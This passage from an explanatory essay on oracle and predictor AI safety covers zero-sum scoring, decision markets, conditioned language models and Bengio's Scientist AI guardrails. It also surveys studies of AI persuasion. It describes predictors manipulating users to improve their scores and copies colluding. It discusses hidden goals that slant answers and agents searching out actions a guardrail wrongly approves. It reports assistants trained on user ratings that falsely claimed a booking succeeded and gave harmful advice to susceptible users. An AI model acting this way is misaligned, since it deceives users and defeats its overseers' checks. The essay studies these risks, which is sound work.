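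Hudson tried two versions of the zero-sum score. One trained a model against a frozen copy of itself that made identical forecasts. The other randomly switched off parts of the network, a technique called *dropout*, to get two slightly different forecasts from one model. In both, forecasts became more accurate for the chosen actions and across all eight actions, and the user's benefit kept rising.

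A second experiment started with a model that had already learned to manipulate the user. Training it against an identical copy reduced the manipulation about as well as a stop-gradient, which leaves the forecast's influence out of the training calculation. The expected score shows why. If $D_a$ is the chance that the user takes action $a$, the first forecaster expects

$$\sum_a D_a\,\big[s(p_{1,a},q_a)-s(p_{2,a},q_a)\big]$$

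When the two forecasts are identical, every bracket is zero, so the adviser can't raise its score by changing the user's choice, only by forecasting more accurately. A stop-gradient has almost the same effect.

The dropout version removed the manipulation faster and left users better off. Its advantage was statistically significant over the stop-gradient version but not over the identical copy. Hudson suggests that small disagreements help because they give the more accurate forecaster an incentive to get its action chosen, which helps the model unlearn its earlier habit of steering the user away.

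The experiments show that zero-sum training can work, but not that developers need it, because in this kind of training a stop-gradient would also have kept the models from learning to manipulate. Competition would matter more for a system that searches for the highest-scoring forecast, or one that developers select by its results, because a stop-gradient doesn't remove the incentives that search and selection create. Hudson didn't test either kind of system. The simulated user also had some chance of choosing any action, whereas the main theorem is about a person who always takes the best one. In another test, the simulated user never chose actions that looked worse than the median, and the results barely changed.

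### When the predictors know different things

The proof assumes that all the predictors have access to the true probabilities. If one has much less information than the other, subtracting its score no longer cancels the gain from a predictable option. Suppose the manager's second predictor has no information and puts every option at 50%, so its log score is always −0.693. The first predictor, if accurate, earns 0 when the manager takes option 1 and 0.131 when the manager takes option 2.

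The adviser can also get the manager to take the worse option if the manager averages the two forecasts. The adviser falsely says 20% for option 1 and truthfully says 25% for option 2, while the other forecast is 50% for both. The averages are 35% and 37.5%, so the manager takes option 2.

Hudson leaves this problem open but considers it less worrying when both forecasts come from one model, citing the dropout experiment as evidence. That evidence is weak because dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, creates small differences that favour neither forecast for long. A predictor with access to a hospital's private records would have a lasting advantage over one without it, and could learn which options make that advantage largest.

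Two copies of one model have the same knowledge, but they can also collude more easily. Their scores add up to zero, so they can't both gain points from a joint lie and have no reason to collude if they care only about points. They wouldn't both lose points either, so the design relies on each copy being able to gain points by exposing the other. Copies that expect to make identical choices, as copies of a counterfactual oracle might, would see no such opportunity. They would score zero whether they lied or told the truth, so even a slight preference about what happens in the world could determine which they do.

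### When people don't follow the rule

Acting on the most favourable forecast can look reckless. If one predictor forecasts that a new drug will kill 1% of patients and the other forecasts 40%, the rule requires doctors to act on the 1%. This conflict never arises in equilibrium, where both forecasts match for the option people take. Real models' forecasts will often differ, especially early in training, and Hudson acknowledges that people may refuse to ignore one of the two. If the predictors forecast that doctors will abandon the rule, the proof no longer describes the predictors' incentives.

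Hudson proves that averaging the forecasts also works with two predictors. With three, they can get stuck on a bad choice. For example, one treatment might succeed 90% of the time and another 80%, while all three predictors forecast 1% for the better one and 80% for the other. Even if one predictor raised its forecast for the better treatment to 100% and cut its forecast for the other to zero, the averages would be 34% and about 53%. Doctors would still choose the worse treatment, and nobody would score the false 1% forecasts. Two predictors acting together could change the choice and benefit from it, and Hudson proves that averaging works for larger groups if predictors can form such alliances. Picking one predictor at random and following its forecasts works without alliances.

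### Choosing at random

Giving every option some chance of being taken can keep a single adviser honest. Chen, Kash and colleagues developed this remedy in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* for markets where experts forecast the result of each option and earn money for improving on the previous forecast.

In their example, a project manager can hire developer A or developer B. The market forecasts a 60% chance that A will finish on time and an 80% chance that B will. An expert agrees about B but believes that A's chance is 70%. If she reports her beliefs honestly, the manager hires B and she earns nothing, because she hasn't improved the forecast for B. If she pretends that B is incompetent and pushes the forecast for B below 70%, the manager hires A and she earns money for improving the forecast for A.

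Chen and colleagues have the manager choose at random, with probabilities that may strongly favour the better candidate, and divide the expert's score by the probability of the option chosen. An option with probability $d_a$ and score $s$ therefore contributes $d_a \times s/d_a = s$ to the expected score. The probability cancels, so the expert can't gain by changing it.

In the earlier project example, the manager could take the better-looking option 99% of the time and the other option 1%. An honest adviser's expected score is then $-0.693-0.562=-1.255$. If the adviser instead forecasts 20% for option 1, the manager favours option 2, but the adviser's expected score falls to −1.479 because the false forecast still counts in full.

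Chen and colleagues prove that honesty about every option can be the single best policy for an adviser only if every option has some chance of being chosen. If two experts disagree only about an option that nobody will ever choose, they expect the same score for any given report, so no scoring rule can give each of them a reason to report their own belief.

Keeping the adviser honest this way would harm some patients. If the intensive-care unit withheld extra care from a random 1% of patients, ten out of 1,000 would go without it, and about seven of those ten would die as a result. That is far fewer than the roughly 700 extra deaths that a manipulative adviser would cause, but few hospitals would agree to it. A smaller chance would spare more patients but make the scores more extreme. At 1%, every score for the unlikely option is multiplied by 100, and as the chance approaches zero, the most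 the organiser might have to pay grows without limit. Hudson adds that people may not know exactly how likely they were to take each action, and that tiny chances require enormous amounts of training data.

Programs can learn under this kind of scoring, at least in simulations. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, used it to train several programs that each held part of the information needed for a decision, and report that the programs learned the task.

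Hudson combines randomness with competition. If two or more predictors have zero-sum scores, people can limit the random choice to options they would be willing to take if they knew the truth. The predictors then have a strict incentive to be honest about all of those options, and nobody has to risk a catastrophic one. This would help developers who train a system on the predicted results of many actions but can try only one.

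### Paying the adviser by results

Another remedy is to give the adviser a stake in the outcome. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that an adviser who owns shares in a project will recommend the best action, and that selling the shares at a range of prices also reveals how well the adviser expects the project to go.

The intensive-care unit could offer 99 shares that each pay $1 if the patient survives, priced at 1 cent, 2 cents and so on up to 99 cents. With extra care the patient has an 80% chance of surviving, so a share is worth 80 cents on average. The adviser buys every share that costs less than that and expects a total profit of $31.60. If it recommended withholding the extra care, each share would be worth 10 cents on average and its expected profit would be only 45 cents. It therefore recommends the extra care, and the unit can infer from the number of shares it buys that it expects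 80% of such patients to live.

In the intensive-care example, the shares make honesty optimal with only one adviser. Hudson presents zero-sum competition as the only way to make honesty optimal there, but that is true only of rules that treat all outcomes alike. The shares treat survival as better than death, which is hardly controversial.

With shares, the unit learns less than it would from a full forecast. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a single adviser can have a strict incentive to be honest only about which action is best and the expected value of taking it. If the unit also paid for an accurate forecast of a particular complication, the adviser would have a reason to recommend whichever treatment made that complication easiest to predict. With several advisers, the unit must also prevent them from betting against the project, since an adviser that profits from deaths has a reason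 to recommend bad treatment.

The method is much harder to use when people can't easily value the result. A minister choosing between two tax reforms would have to assign a number to every combination of growth, poverty and pollution that might follow. It would be easier to wait and value only the result that occurred. But if the adviser's reward depends on her verdict, it gains by recommending whatever will please her or make her easier to please. Hudson raises the related objection that some outcomes may change what people value or their ability to report it.

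If people can put a value on the results, they could divide the work between two advisers. One recommends a treatment and earns shares in the patient's survival. The other then forecasts the results of that treatment in detail and earns an ordinary accuracy score. Unlike zero-sum scoring, this doesn't require the two advisers to know the same things. But the hospital has to follow the recommendation even if the forecast is alarming, because otherwise the second adviser could use its forecast to influence the choice.

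## Predictors trained without reward for the effects of their answers

Zero-sum scores and shares address the problem of an adviser whose answers can affect its own score. Training on old records avoids that problem, at least during training, because a forecast cannot change events that have already happened. Training therefore never rewards the system for influencing anyone.

Suppose the records pair each question $x_i$ with an outcome $y_i$, and training minimises

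$$\sum_i \big(Q(x_i)-y_i\big)^2$$

where $Q(x_i)$ is the system's forecast. Each $y_i$ is a fixed number, so the extra term that rewarded the newspaper for making a bank run more predictable is zero here.

The argument correctly shows that training won't directly reinforce manipulation, but it leaves open what kind of system training will produce, because systems with very different aims can give identical answers about the past.

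### What old records leave undetermined

Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, call an oracle "consequence-blind" if it chooses its predictions without considering their effects, and "consequence-aware" if it considers those effects. Old records include no case in which the oracle's own prediction affected the outcome, so training on them can't teach the oracle to be one rather than the other.

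The example of the newspaper's bank shows that equally well-trained systems could behave very differently. Each of these rules produces the same forecasts on old records, and so has the same error.

| Rule the system has learned | Forecast it publishes for the bank |
|---|---|
| Report how likely a run is if nobody reads the forecast | 10% |
| Report a forecast that will be accurate after publication | 10%, 60% or 90% |
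| Report whichever forecast has the best expected score | 100% |

Hudson and Treutlein give a reason to expect plain reporting rather than score-seeking. A system that seeks the best score must work out the probabilities and then do a further calculation with them. On old records, under a proper scoring rule, that calculation always returns the probability it started from, so training that favours simple solutions should drop it. This argument is plausible, but it counts against only the last rule in the table. An honest reporter that allows for its own influence could still give any of three accurate forecasts, and nothing in its training determines which.

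They also conjecture that self-confirming forecasts will tend to predict outcomes their readers consider good. If an oracle forecasts that a merger will ruin both companies, the directors will probably cancel it, which would keep the forecast from coming true. One exception is a forecast that share prices will fall, which gives each investor good reason to sell, even though investors as a group then lose money.

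Training on old records doesn't determine how far ahead a system looks, either, because the next question in them never depends on the last answer. In training, a system that aims to get each answer right therefore does exactly as well as one that aims for the best lifetime record. After release, a system that maximises total accuracy has a reason to attract a rapid stream of easy questions, and one that minimises total error has a reason to stop people asking anything. Hudson and Treutlein thought training might well produce systems that care only about single answers by default, but they knew of no way to guarantee or test for this.

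Similarly, being accurate when making a forecast is different from being proved right later. Suppose an oracle tells a minister on Monday that a strike is 90% likely, and on Wednesday a union leader asks it for advice. An oracle that aims to be proved right has a reason to recommend striking. Training on old records can't reveal this aim because the system never has a chance to act between the forecast and the result.

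An oracle asked to predict an imaginary world in which nobody reads its answer could still choose that answer to influence the people who will read it. Similarly, someone asked whether Harry Potter could beat Superman knows that the fight is fictional, but may still choose the answer that will impress their friends. Hudson and Treutlein would prefer a system that doesn't know it can affect the world, but they doubt that developers could reliably remove that knowledge. A system might infer its own existence from a fact as ordinary as "machines can make predictions".

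An excellent record on past events can't rule out a manipulative system, although none of this makes one likely. Developers therefore need some other reason for confidence.

### Asking a language model to continue a document

Developers first train a large language model to predict existing text, which its predictions cannot change. The trained model gives a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Users can set conditions on the prediction, which researchers call *conditioning*, by choosing how the text begins. If $c$ is the beginning and $d$ the rest of the document, the model estimates $P(d\mid c)$, the probability of $d$ given $c$.

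A user who wants advice on a heart drug could type the heading of a medical journal, an article title and the name of a respected cardiologist. The model then predicts what the cardiologist would have written, not whether the drug works, though the two answers may be close if the cardiologist is good.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, examines how people might use much more capable models this way, for example by asking for AI safety research that nobody has written yet. Hubinger and his colleagues were hopeful about training such models, because predicting text is a simple objective, but they were more worried about what an accurate model would predict.

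Asking a predictor for a remarkable document causes a problem. If few people could have written the document but an advanced AI easily could, an accurate predictor should rate an AI as the more likely author.

| Document requested | Dangerous AIs as a share of possible authors | Chance that such an AI would write it | Chance that a human would | Chance that a dangerous AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
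| Breakthrough, dated 2040 | 5% | 20% | 0.1% | 91% |
| Modest advance, dated 2040 | 5% | 50% | 5% | 34% |
| Breakthrough, from a time when such AIs are rare | 0.1% | 20% | 0.1% | 17% |
| Modest advance, from a time when such AIs are rare | 0.1% | 50% | 5% | 1% |

In the top row, the model's best prediction is whatever a dangerous AI would have published in 2040, including anything it would have written to mislead people. The reader then receives manipulative text even though training never rewarded the model for influencing anyone.

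The main remedy is to choose conditions that make a human author likely, such as an earlier date, a named researcher or a world where AI development has stopped. The table shows that asking for less also helps. These remedies limit what people can learn. Hudson and Treutlein point out that a world without AI might still produce useful safety research but wouldn't produce good policies for delaying the release of advanced AI. Nobody can check the answers against the imagined world, so training could also favour an easily predicted version of that world over a realistic one.

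A more ambitious use is to ask for the plan that people followed in a future where things went well, then carry it out. *Conditioning Predictive Models* warns that the more people ask for, the less likely the condition becomes, and the greater the risk that the predicted author is not what it seems. A dangerous AI could also write a convincing account of a future that went well. The approach can do much better than hoping for a good future, but mainly if the model assigns a probability substantially below 50% to a hostile superintelligence already existing. Above that, asking for text from an early date no longer helps, because the AI may already be among the authors.

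Even when the predicted authors are human, they might recommend something unsafe, and the model might actually be a deceptive agent that is behaving like a predictor for now.

### What reinforcement learning changed

These remedies assume a model trained only to predict text, and the leading assistants are no longer trained that way. Yoshua Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) describes three kinds of reinforcement learning that now follow the first stage of training. One rewards a model for reasoning its way to answers that a program can check, another for completing tasks with software tools or by dealing with people, and the third for giving replies that human raters approve of. In the last two, the reward can depend directly on an output's effect on the world or a reader, so the argument that training doesn't reward such effects doesn't apply.

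Some of the original prediction can survive. Developers often penalise a model for drifting from its first-stage predictions. If $r(d)$ is the reward for an output and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the highest-scoring model gives each output a probability proportional to

$$P(d\mid c)\,e^{\,r(d)/\beta}$$

When the penalty is strong, this can fairly be described as another condition on the prediction, one that favours outputs with high rewards. Suppose the original model writes a genuine solution to a programming task 99% of the time and one that tricks the tests 1% of the time. The genuine solution passes one time in five, for an average reward of 0.2, while the trick always gets a reward of 1. With $\beta$ at 1, the trick's share rises only to about 2%. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 weakens the penalty and raises the share to 97%, so the output depends far more on the reward than on what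 anyone would have written.

Developers could use the model from before reinforcement learning, but it would lack the reasoning ability that this training adds. Bengio also doubts that the earlier training on human text is harmless. People with goals wrote that text, so a model that imitates it also reproduces traces of their goals, including a concern for staying alive.

### How Scientist AI separates facts from claims

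Bengio, a Turing Award winner, founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build a predictor that doesn't imitate people. His design, Scientist AI, first appeared in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which argues that dangerous agency needs intelligence, goals and *affordances* (ways to act on the world). Scientist AI is supposed to have intelligence but no goals and very few affordances.

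The 2025 design has two parts. A *world model* proposes theories that would explain the data, and an *inference engine* uses them to answer questions. If $D$ is the data and $W$ a theory, the probability of $y$ given $x$ is an average over theories:

$$P(y\mid x,D)=\sum_W P(W\mid x,D)\,P(y\mid x,W)$$

Suppose the operators of a chemical plant ask an AI how likely an explosion is if they raise the pressure in a tank. One theory of the tank's behaviour has a 70% probability of being correct and implies a 0.1% chance of an explosion, while another has a 30% probability and implies a 20% chance. Weighting the two theories by their probabilities gives about a 6% chance of an explosion. A system that relied only on the more probable theory would answer 0.1%, and the operators might raise the pressure.

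*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the design further. Before training, a program sorts the data into facts and claims. Measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as facts. Nearly everything else becomes a record that somebody said something. When the Flat Earth Society's website states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, the system learns only that the website stated it. It treats "the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards" as a separate statement, whose probability it has to infer.

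With this distinction, the user can ask whether the heart drug works instead of what a cardiologist would write about it. The distinction also helps with dangerous authors, because the system treats an AI's manipulative essay as evidence about what an AI wrote rather than as text to continue.

Most text outside science consists of claims, so the system might never learn to judge the facts behind them. To prevent this, whenever the data include a claim, the system must treat the claim's truth as one possible explanation of why someone made it. Bengio and colleagues expect the system to favor factual explanations because a single fact can explain many claims. If hundreds of ships' logs mention a reef in the same place, a real reef explains them better than hundreds of separate mistakes. Myths are harder to rule out because sailors may have copied one another's charts, and the system would have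 to weigh that explanation too. Bengio and colleagues present the success of factual explanations as an assumption to test experimentally.

For difficult questions, the design adds an *Explainer*, which suggests intermediate statements that might bear on the answer. The *Predictor*, which estimates probabilities, then judges each statement and averages over several sets of them. If the question is whether a mathematical conjecture is true, the Explainer might suggest the steps of a possible proof. Users can read these steps, and the final probability depends on them, which would not be the case for an explanation written afterwards to reassure the reader.

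### Keeping consequences out of training

Bengio and colleagues forbid any part of training from favouring a Predictor because of what its answers would cause. The rule covers the choice between saved versions of the system as well as the reward, because Krueger and colleagues found that selection between copies could bring out an incentive to influence events even when ordinary training did not. The rule is hard for a business to follow. If a company withdraws versions that customers dislike and keeps the ones they enjoy, it is selecting Predictors by their effects, even if its training code does not.

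They also express the aim mathematically. Imagine relabelling future events in a way that leaves the past and all the starting probabilities unchanged, as when heads and tails swap places for a fair coin. If $\sigma$ is the relabelling, a Predictor is *consequence-invariant* when

$$Q(y\mid x)=Q(\sigma y\mid \sigma x)$$

for every such $\sigma$. A Predictor that favoured heads without any evidence would fail this test.

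In their example, a counter moves one step left or right each turn. If the Predictor publishes a probability between 25% and 75% for a step to the right, that becomes the true probability. Every forecast in that range is a fixed point, so a Predictor could steer the counter and never be wrong. To steer it towards +10 from both sides of zero, the Predictor would have to publish more than 50% at both positions 3 and −3. The symmetry between left and right rules that out, because a forecast of 60% at 3 requires one of 40% at −3.

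The symmetry still allows the Predictor to steer the counter towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap, which could be large. The test protects against steering only where an outcome has an equally probable counterpart that can't be distinguished from it using the evidence. Heads in a coin toss has tails as its counterpart, but it is hard to think of one for a company cornering the market for computer chips.

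To handle self-confirming predictions, the 2025 proposal had users ask what would happen if someone deleted the answer. In the 2026 version, the Predictor estimates what would happen if its operators published a given forecast. Ordinary software around it, called the *scaffold*, uses these estimates to look for forecasts that would stay accurate. For the bank, it would find 10%, 60% and 90%, then choose one by a written rule, such as preferring the forecast that leads to the least harm. The people who write the rule are still choosing the bank's future, but the rule is open to inspection.

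If no forecast would stay accurate once published, the scaffold can publish the one that comes closest. This rule is a poor one for the intensive care unit, because it leads to the same 70% forecast and the same deaths as maximising the score.

A *guardrail* provides another check. It asks the Predictor how much an answer would raise the odds of a specified harm $H$ compared with saying nothing:

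$$\ln\frac{P(H\mid \text{publish})}{1-P(H\mid \text{publish})}-\ln\frac{P(H\mid \text{withhold})}{1-P(H\mid \text{withhold})}$$

The system withholds the answer if the result reaches a set threshold. A run on the bank is 10% likely if the newspaper publishes nothing, so a forecast of 90% scores about 4.4 and a forecast of 10% scores zero. With a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail would block only the 90% forecast.

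The guardrail assumes that withholding a forecast is safe. In the intensive care unit, it would block the forecast of 70% if doctors gave extra care whenever they had no forecast. But if they gave no extra care without one, 90% of the patients would die either way. The guardrail would then let the forecast through because it would add no harm.

### What LawZero has proved, assumed and planned

Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact probabilities, given the data and the starting assumptions, are consequence-invariant. No real system can calculate them, so their main theorem concerns imperfect Predictors. They call a Predictor dangerous if its answers raise the odds of a specified harm by more than an agreed amount even with the guardrail in place. At every stage of training, they prove,

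$$P(\text{dangerous Predictor})\le C\times R$$

Here $R$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error, measured before training begins, and $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply such a share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

The proof is short because it assumes the hard part. The bound is reassuring only if $R$ and $C$ are small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate either in practice.

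The argument for a small $R$ is that serious harm usually takes many coordinated mistakes. Suppose the Predictor acts as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and that harming 100 users would require it to approve 100 dangerous replies to each. If 1% of Predictors would make any given one of these 10,000 mistakes, and the mistakes were independent, the share that would make them all would be $0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}$.

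Almost all of that reassurance comes from assuming that mistakes in different replies are independent, which is a poor assumption for neural networks. A network that misses the danger in one conversation about fasting will probably miss it in similar ones. If 1% of Predictors had a blind spot that covered all 10,000 replies, the share of dangerous Predictors would be 1%. Bengio and colleagues describe the calculation as illustrative and say the theorem doesn't depend on independence. They also accept that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if harmful mistakes barely affect the training error. The size of $R$ therefore has to be measured experimentally.

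The no-reward argument also supports a small $C$. Nothing in training refers to the consequences of an answer, so training could concentrate on dangerous Predictors only by accident. Researchers could test both claims by training many Predictors to a similar level of error and searching for dangerous ones. Finding several would refute the claims, while finding none would be weaker evidence in their favor because the search might have missed some.

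A simpler result doesn't need $C$. With enough computing, the Predictor should approach the exact probabilities, so it should become safe if a guardrail using those probabilities would be safe. This gives no assurance about the finite systems people will actually use.

The 2026 paper reports no experiments. It sets out what the program that sorts facts from claims must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. One test it suggests for future work is to retrain an ordinary language model on sorted data and see whether the model becomes safer or reasons more accurately. The full design wouldn't start from an existing language model.

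According to Be Giant's promotional article *How to keep AI in check?* (2026), LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail that would estimate the risk of actions proposed by other companies' AI systems and block the dangerous ones. In September 2026 the Canadian and German governments gave LawZero 300 million Canadian dollars, as BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports. The money will pay for researchers, computing and an office in Berlin.

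### Hidden goals

A network trained only to predict could still develop a goal of its own. It might contain a process that answers honestly as long as dishonesty would increase its training error, and later slants its answers when doing so would further that goal. Training wouldn't have removed this tendency to slant answers, even though it wouldn't have rewarded it.

Bengio and colleagues reply that such a process could do serious harm only by slanting many safety forecasts in a consistent direction. The slant would either show up in the Explainer's statements or raise the training error. But their training error is the distance from the exact probabilities, which nobody can compute for most questions. Developers can compare the Predictor's answers with known facts and with one another, but a consistent slant about events nobody has yet observed could pass both comparisons.

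*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a more general reason for doubt. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is what the system considers most probable. Developers can train for truthfulness by rewarding correct answers on matters they can observe, but they can't reward honesty in the same way because they have no direct access to a network's beliefs. Rewarding correct answers is not the same as rewarding honest ones, since an honest answer may be wrong.

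The Explainer reduces this difficulty by making the system state its reasoning in sentences that the Predictor has to evaluate. Bengio and colleagues concede that some of the difficulty remains, because a network may hold information that never appears in words.

### From predictor to agent

Good answers may require planning even if the Predictor has no goals, because a system that chooses its own experiments can learn faster, as Branwen argued. Bengio and colleagues would leave the choice of experiments to people or to the scaffold. If a trained component chooses which database to search, it should be scored on how much the search improves the Predictor's accuracy.

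That measure keeps the component from being rewarded for changing the world only if its tools can't change the world either. Searching a database meets that condition, but running a market survey doesn't, because the questions may alter what customers think. A survey that made opinions more uniform would also make them easier to predict. The designers would therefore have to restrict the tools as well as the objective, and would lose some of the speed that made planning attractive in the dispute over tool AI.

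It is also easy to turn a predictor into an agent. A short program can list possible actions, ask the Predictor how likely each is to achieve some goal, and carry out the best one:

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\; Q(\text{goal}\mid \text{do } a)$$

where "do $a$" means that the program takes action $a$. LawZero expects people to build agents around the Predictor and regards this as an advantage, because the goal is then written in code that people can read. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch. The Predictor estimates the consequences, and the surrounding system adds independent verification and other controls before anything happens.

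The safety theorem doesn't extend to such agents. The theorem sets aside harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes, but a program that searches for effective actions can find and use those mistakes. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in 1,000. If the agent proposes 1,000 different harmful actions, each with an independent chance of being approved, the probability that at least one is approved is $1-0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. This can happen without the agent intending any harm, as long as it keeps trying alternatives after the guardrail rejects the agent's top-rated actions.

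Bengio and colleagues say that a definition of harm able to withstand determined optimisation would arguably solve the whole problem of AI safety, and that theirs needn't be so good because it only guides the guardrail. That is reasonable for a system that answers questions. But an agent that searches for actions the guardrail will approve is also optimising against the definition, so it can get approval for actions that cause harms the definition omits.

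Cost is another obstacle for LawZero, which has to sort its data into facts and claims, train a new model from scratch and, for difficult questions, evaluate several sets of explanations before answering. Bengio and colleagues argue that the sorted data contain everything an ordinary language model learns from, so a model trained on them with the same computing power and network design could in principle be equally capable. They haven't yet shown that this works in practice, while companies can already buy agents for tasks such as accounting.

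Starting with a guardrail is sensible because it can be useful without being better than the agent at accounting. But it must understand what the agent proposes. If the agent writes software too complicated for the Predictor to follow, an honest Predictor will report high uncertainty, and a cautious guardrail will block the software. The company must then either give up the work or raise the threshold.

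## Chat assistants as evidence of manipulation through answers

Hundreds of millions of people ask chat assistants such as ChatGPT questions every week. These assistants influence people mainly through text, which makes them the closest thing to an oracle in everyday use. They are imperfect test cases because many can also search the web, run programs and remember earlier conversations. Developers also train them partly on human approval, a reward that many oracle designs avoid. Bad behaviour by a chat assistant can show that the danger those designs address is real, but it doesn't prove that a counterfactual oracle would behave badly too.

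Evidence that an assistant's answers can change people's minds doesn't show that its training gave it a tendency to try to change them. An assistant might also constantly try to please its users and have almost no effect on them. Researchers have mostly studied ability and tendency in separate experiments.

### How far answers can move people

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared language models with human persuaders in four experiments comprising 18,978 conversations and involving 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an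 AI about something unrelated to politics.

The human persuaders ranged from members of the public to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number of people | Average shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
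|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their improvement was not statistically significant. No debater or member of the public had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

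In the fourth experiment, an AI and 18 professional fundraisers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence, although their firm had collected money for that charity for seven years. Answers can therefore change people's actions as well as their stated opinions, at least when little is at stake.

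The AI's lead seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This supports the 2012 advice to keep an oracle's answers short, but short answers can still persuade. The restricted AI was as persuasive as elite debaters who had trained against it, though 50 words is far more than a low-bandwidth oracle could send.

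When the researchers surveyed people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. An assistant that someone consults every day has many more chances to influence them, but the researchers didn't test whether repeated conversations make the effect last.

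The rules may have helped the AI a little, because the human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or begin typing before their partner had replied. The persuaders were also strangers to their partners, and a trusted friend or doctor might have done better. These experiments are still much stronger evidence than the handful of secret AI-box games, but they measure a much milder effect, since moving an opinion by 13 points on a 100-point scale is far easier than talking a determined gatekeeper into releasing an AI.

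### Persuasion and accuracy

Persuasive answers would be less worrying if they persuaded people only by informing them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models that measured how persuasive the models were and checked the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims. The models that made the most factual claims tended to be the most persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear, added less than one point to their persuasiveness.

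Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions 3.5 points further than an August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower. Selecting replies for predicted persuasiveness made open models 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered their share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The loss of accuracy was a side effect of selecting for persuasion, since the models were never rewarded for saying false things.

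The false claims were probably a by-product of this pressure and not what changed people's minds. When the researchers told a model to use invented information, it made more inaccurate claims but didn't become more persuasive. However, readers can't be relied on to notice false claims. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether participants thought it had made things up. Developers would therefore learn very little about an assistant's truthfulness from readers' ratings.

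### Manipulative tactics without instructions to use them

In both of those studies, the researchers had told the models to persuade. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) came closer to measuring a model's own tendency to manipulate. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, while others read cards with one-sided information.

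Gemini always had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy. In some conversations it also had instructions to use manipulative tactics, and in others it had instructions not to deceive anyone. Another language model searched the policy conversations for tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. It found them in 30.3% of replies when Gemini had been told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when Gemini had only the hidden goal.

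Giving the model a goal about the reader's opinion was therefore enough to produce some manipulative replies. Because the researchers supplied that goal, the 8.8% figure doesn't estimate how often an ordinary assistant manipulates its users. The manipulative tactics also didn't reliably make the model more influential. In the policy conversations, Gemini changed people's views more than the cards did, but instructing it to manipulate made no significant difference. In the food supplement conversations, those instructions did make people more likely to reverse their preference. Counting manipulative phrases is therefore a poor measure of a model's influence.

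### Training on users' ratings

An assistant can acquire a goal of this kind without anyone specifying it, if its training rewards it for how users react. Thumbs-up ratings appeal to developers as a reward because they cost nothing and record what customers like. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the effects of such training with users simulated by other language models. In each round, the assistant talked to the simulated users, they rated its replies, and the training program adjusted it towards the kinds of reply they had liked.

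The assistant began with ordinary safety training, but within a few rounds it was encouraging users to take drugs or steal when they wanted to hear that this was fine. In another setting, users asked it to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the error and gave poor ratings when the assistant mentioned it. The assistant learned to tell them the booking had succeeded, and sometimes tried to talk them out of the trip.

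These behaviours can develop even if very few users reward them. In one version, only 2% of users approved of harmful advice, which would be 10 million people on a service with 500 million users. The assistant learned to recognise these users from clues about their character, and gave them harmful advice while giving everyone else proper advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't change, probably because they didn't contain those clues.

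None of this required long-term planning, since the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Training that rewarded the assistant over as many as ten exchanges became too unstable to produce more harm. Short episodes therefore offer little protection when the reader rates the answer immediately.

The main weakness of the experiments is that the users weren't real. The researchers also chose situations in which they expected trouble, and acknowledged that one was unrealistic. They cited a study from the same year by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human feedback could lead models to mislead real people judging their answers to factual and programming questions.

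### The GPT-4o update

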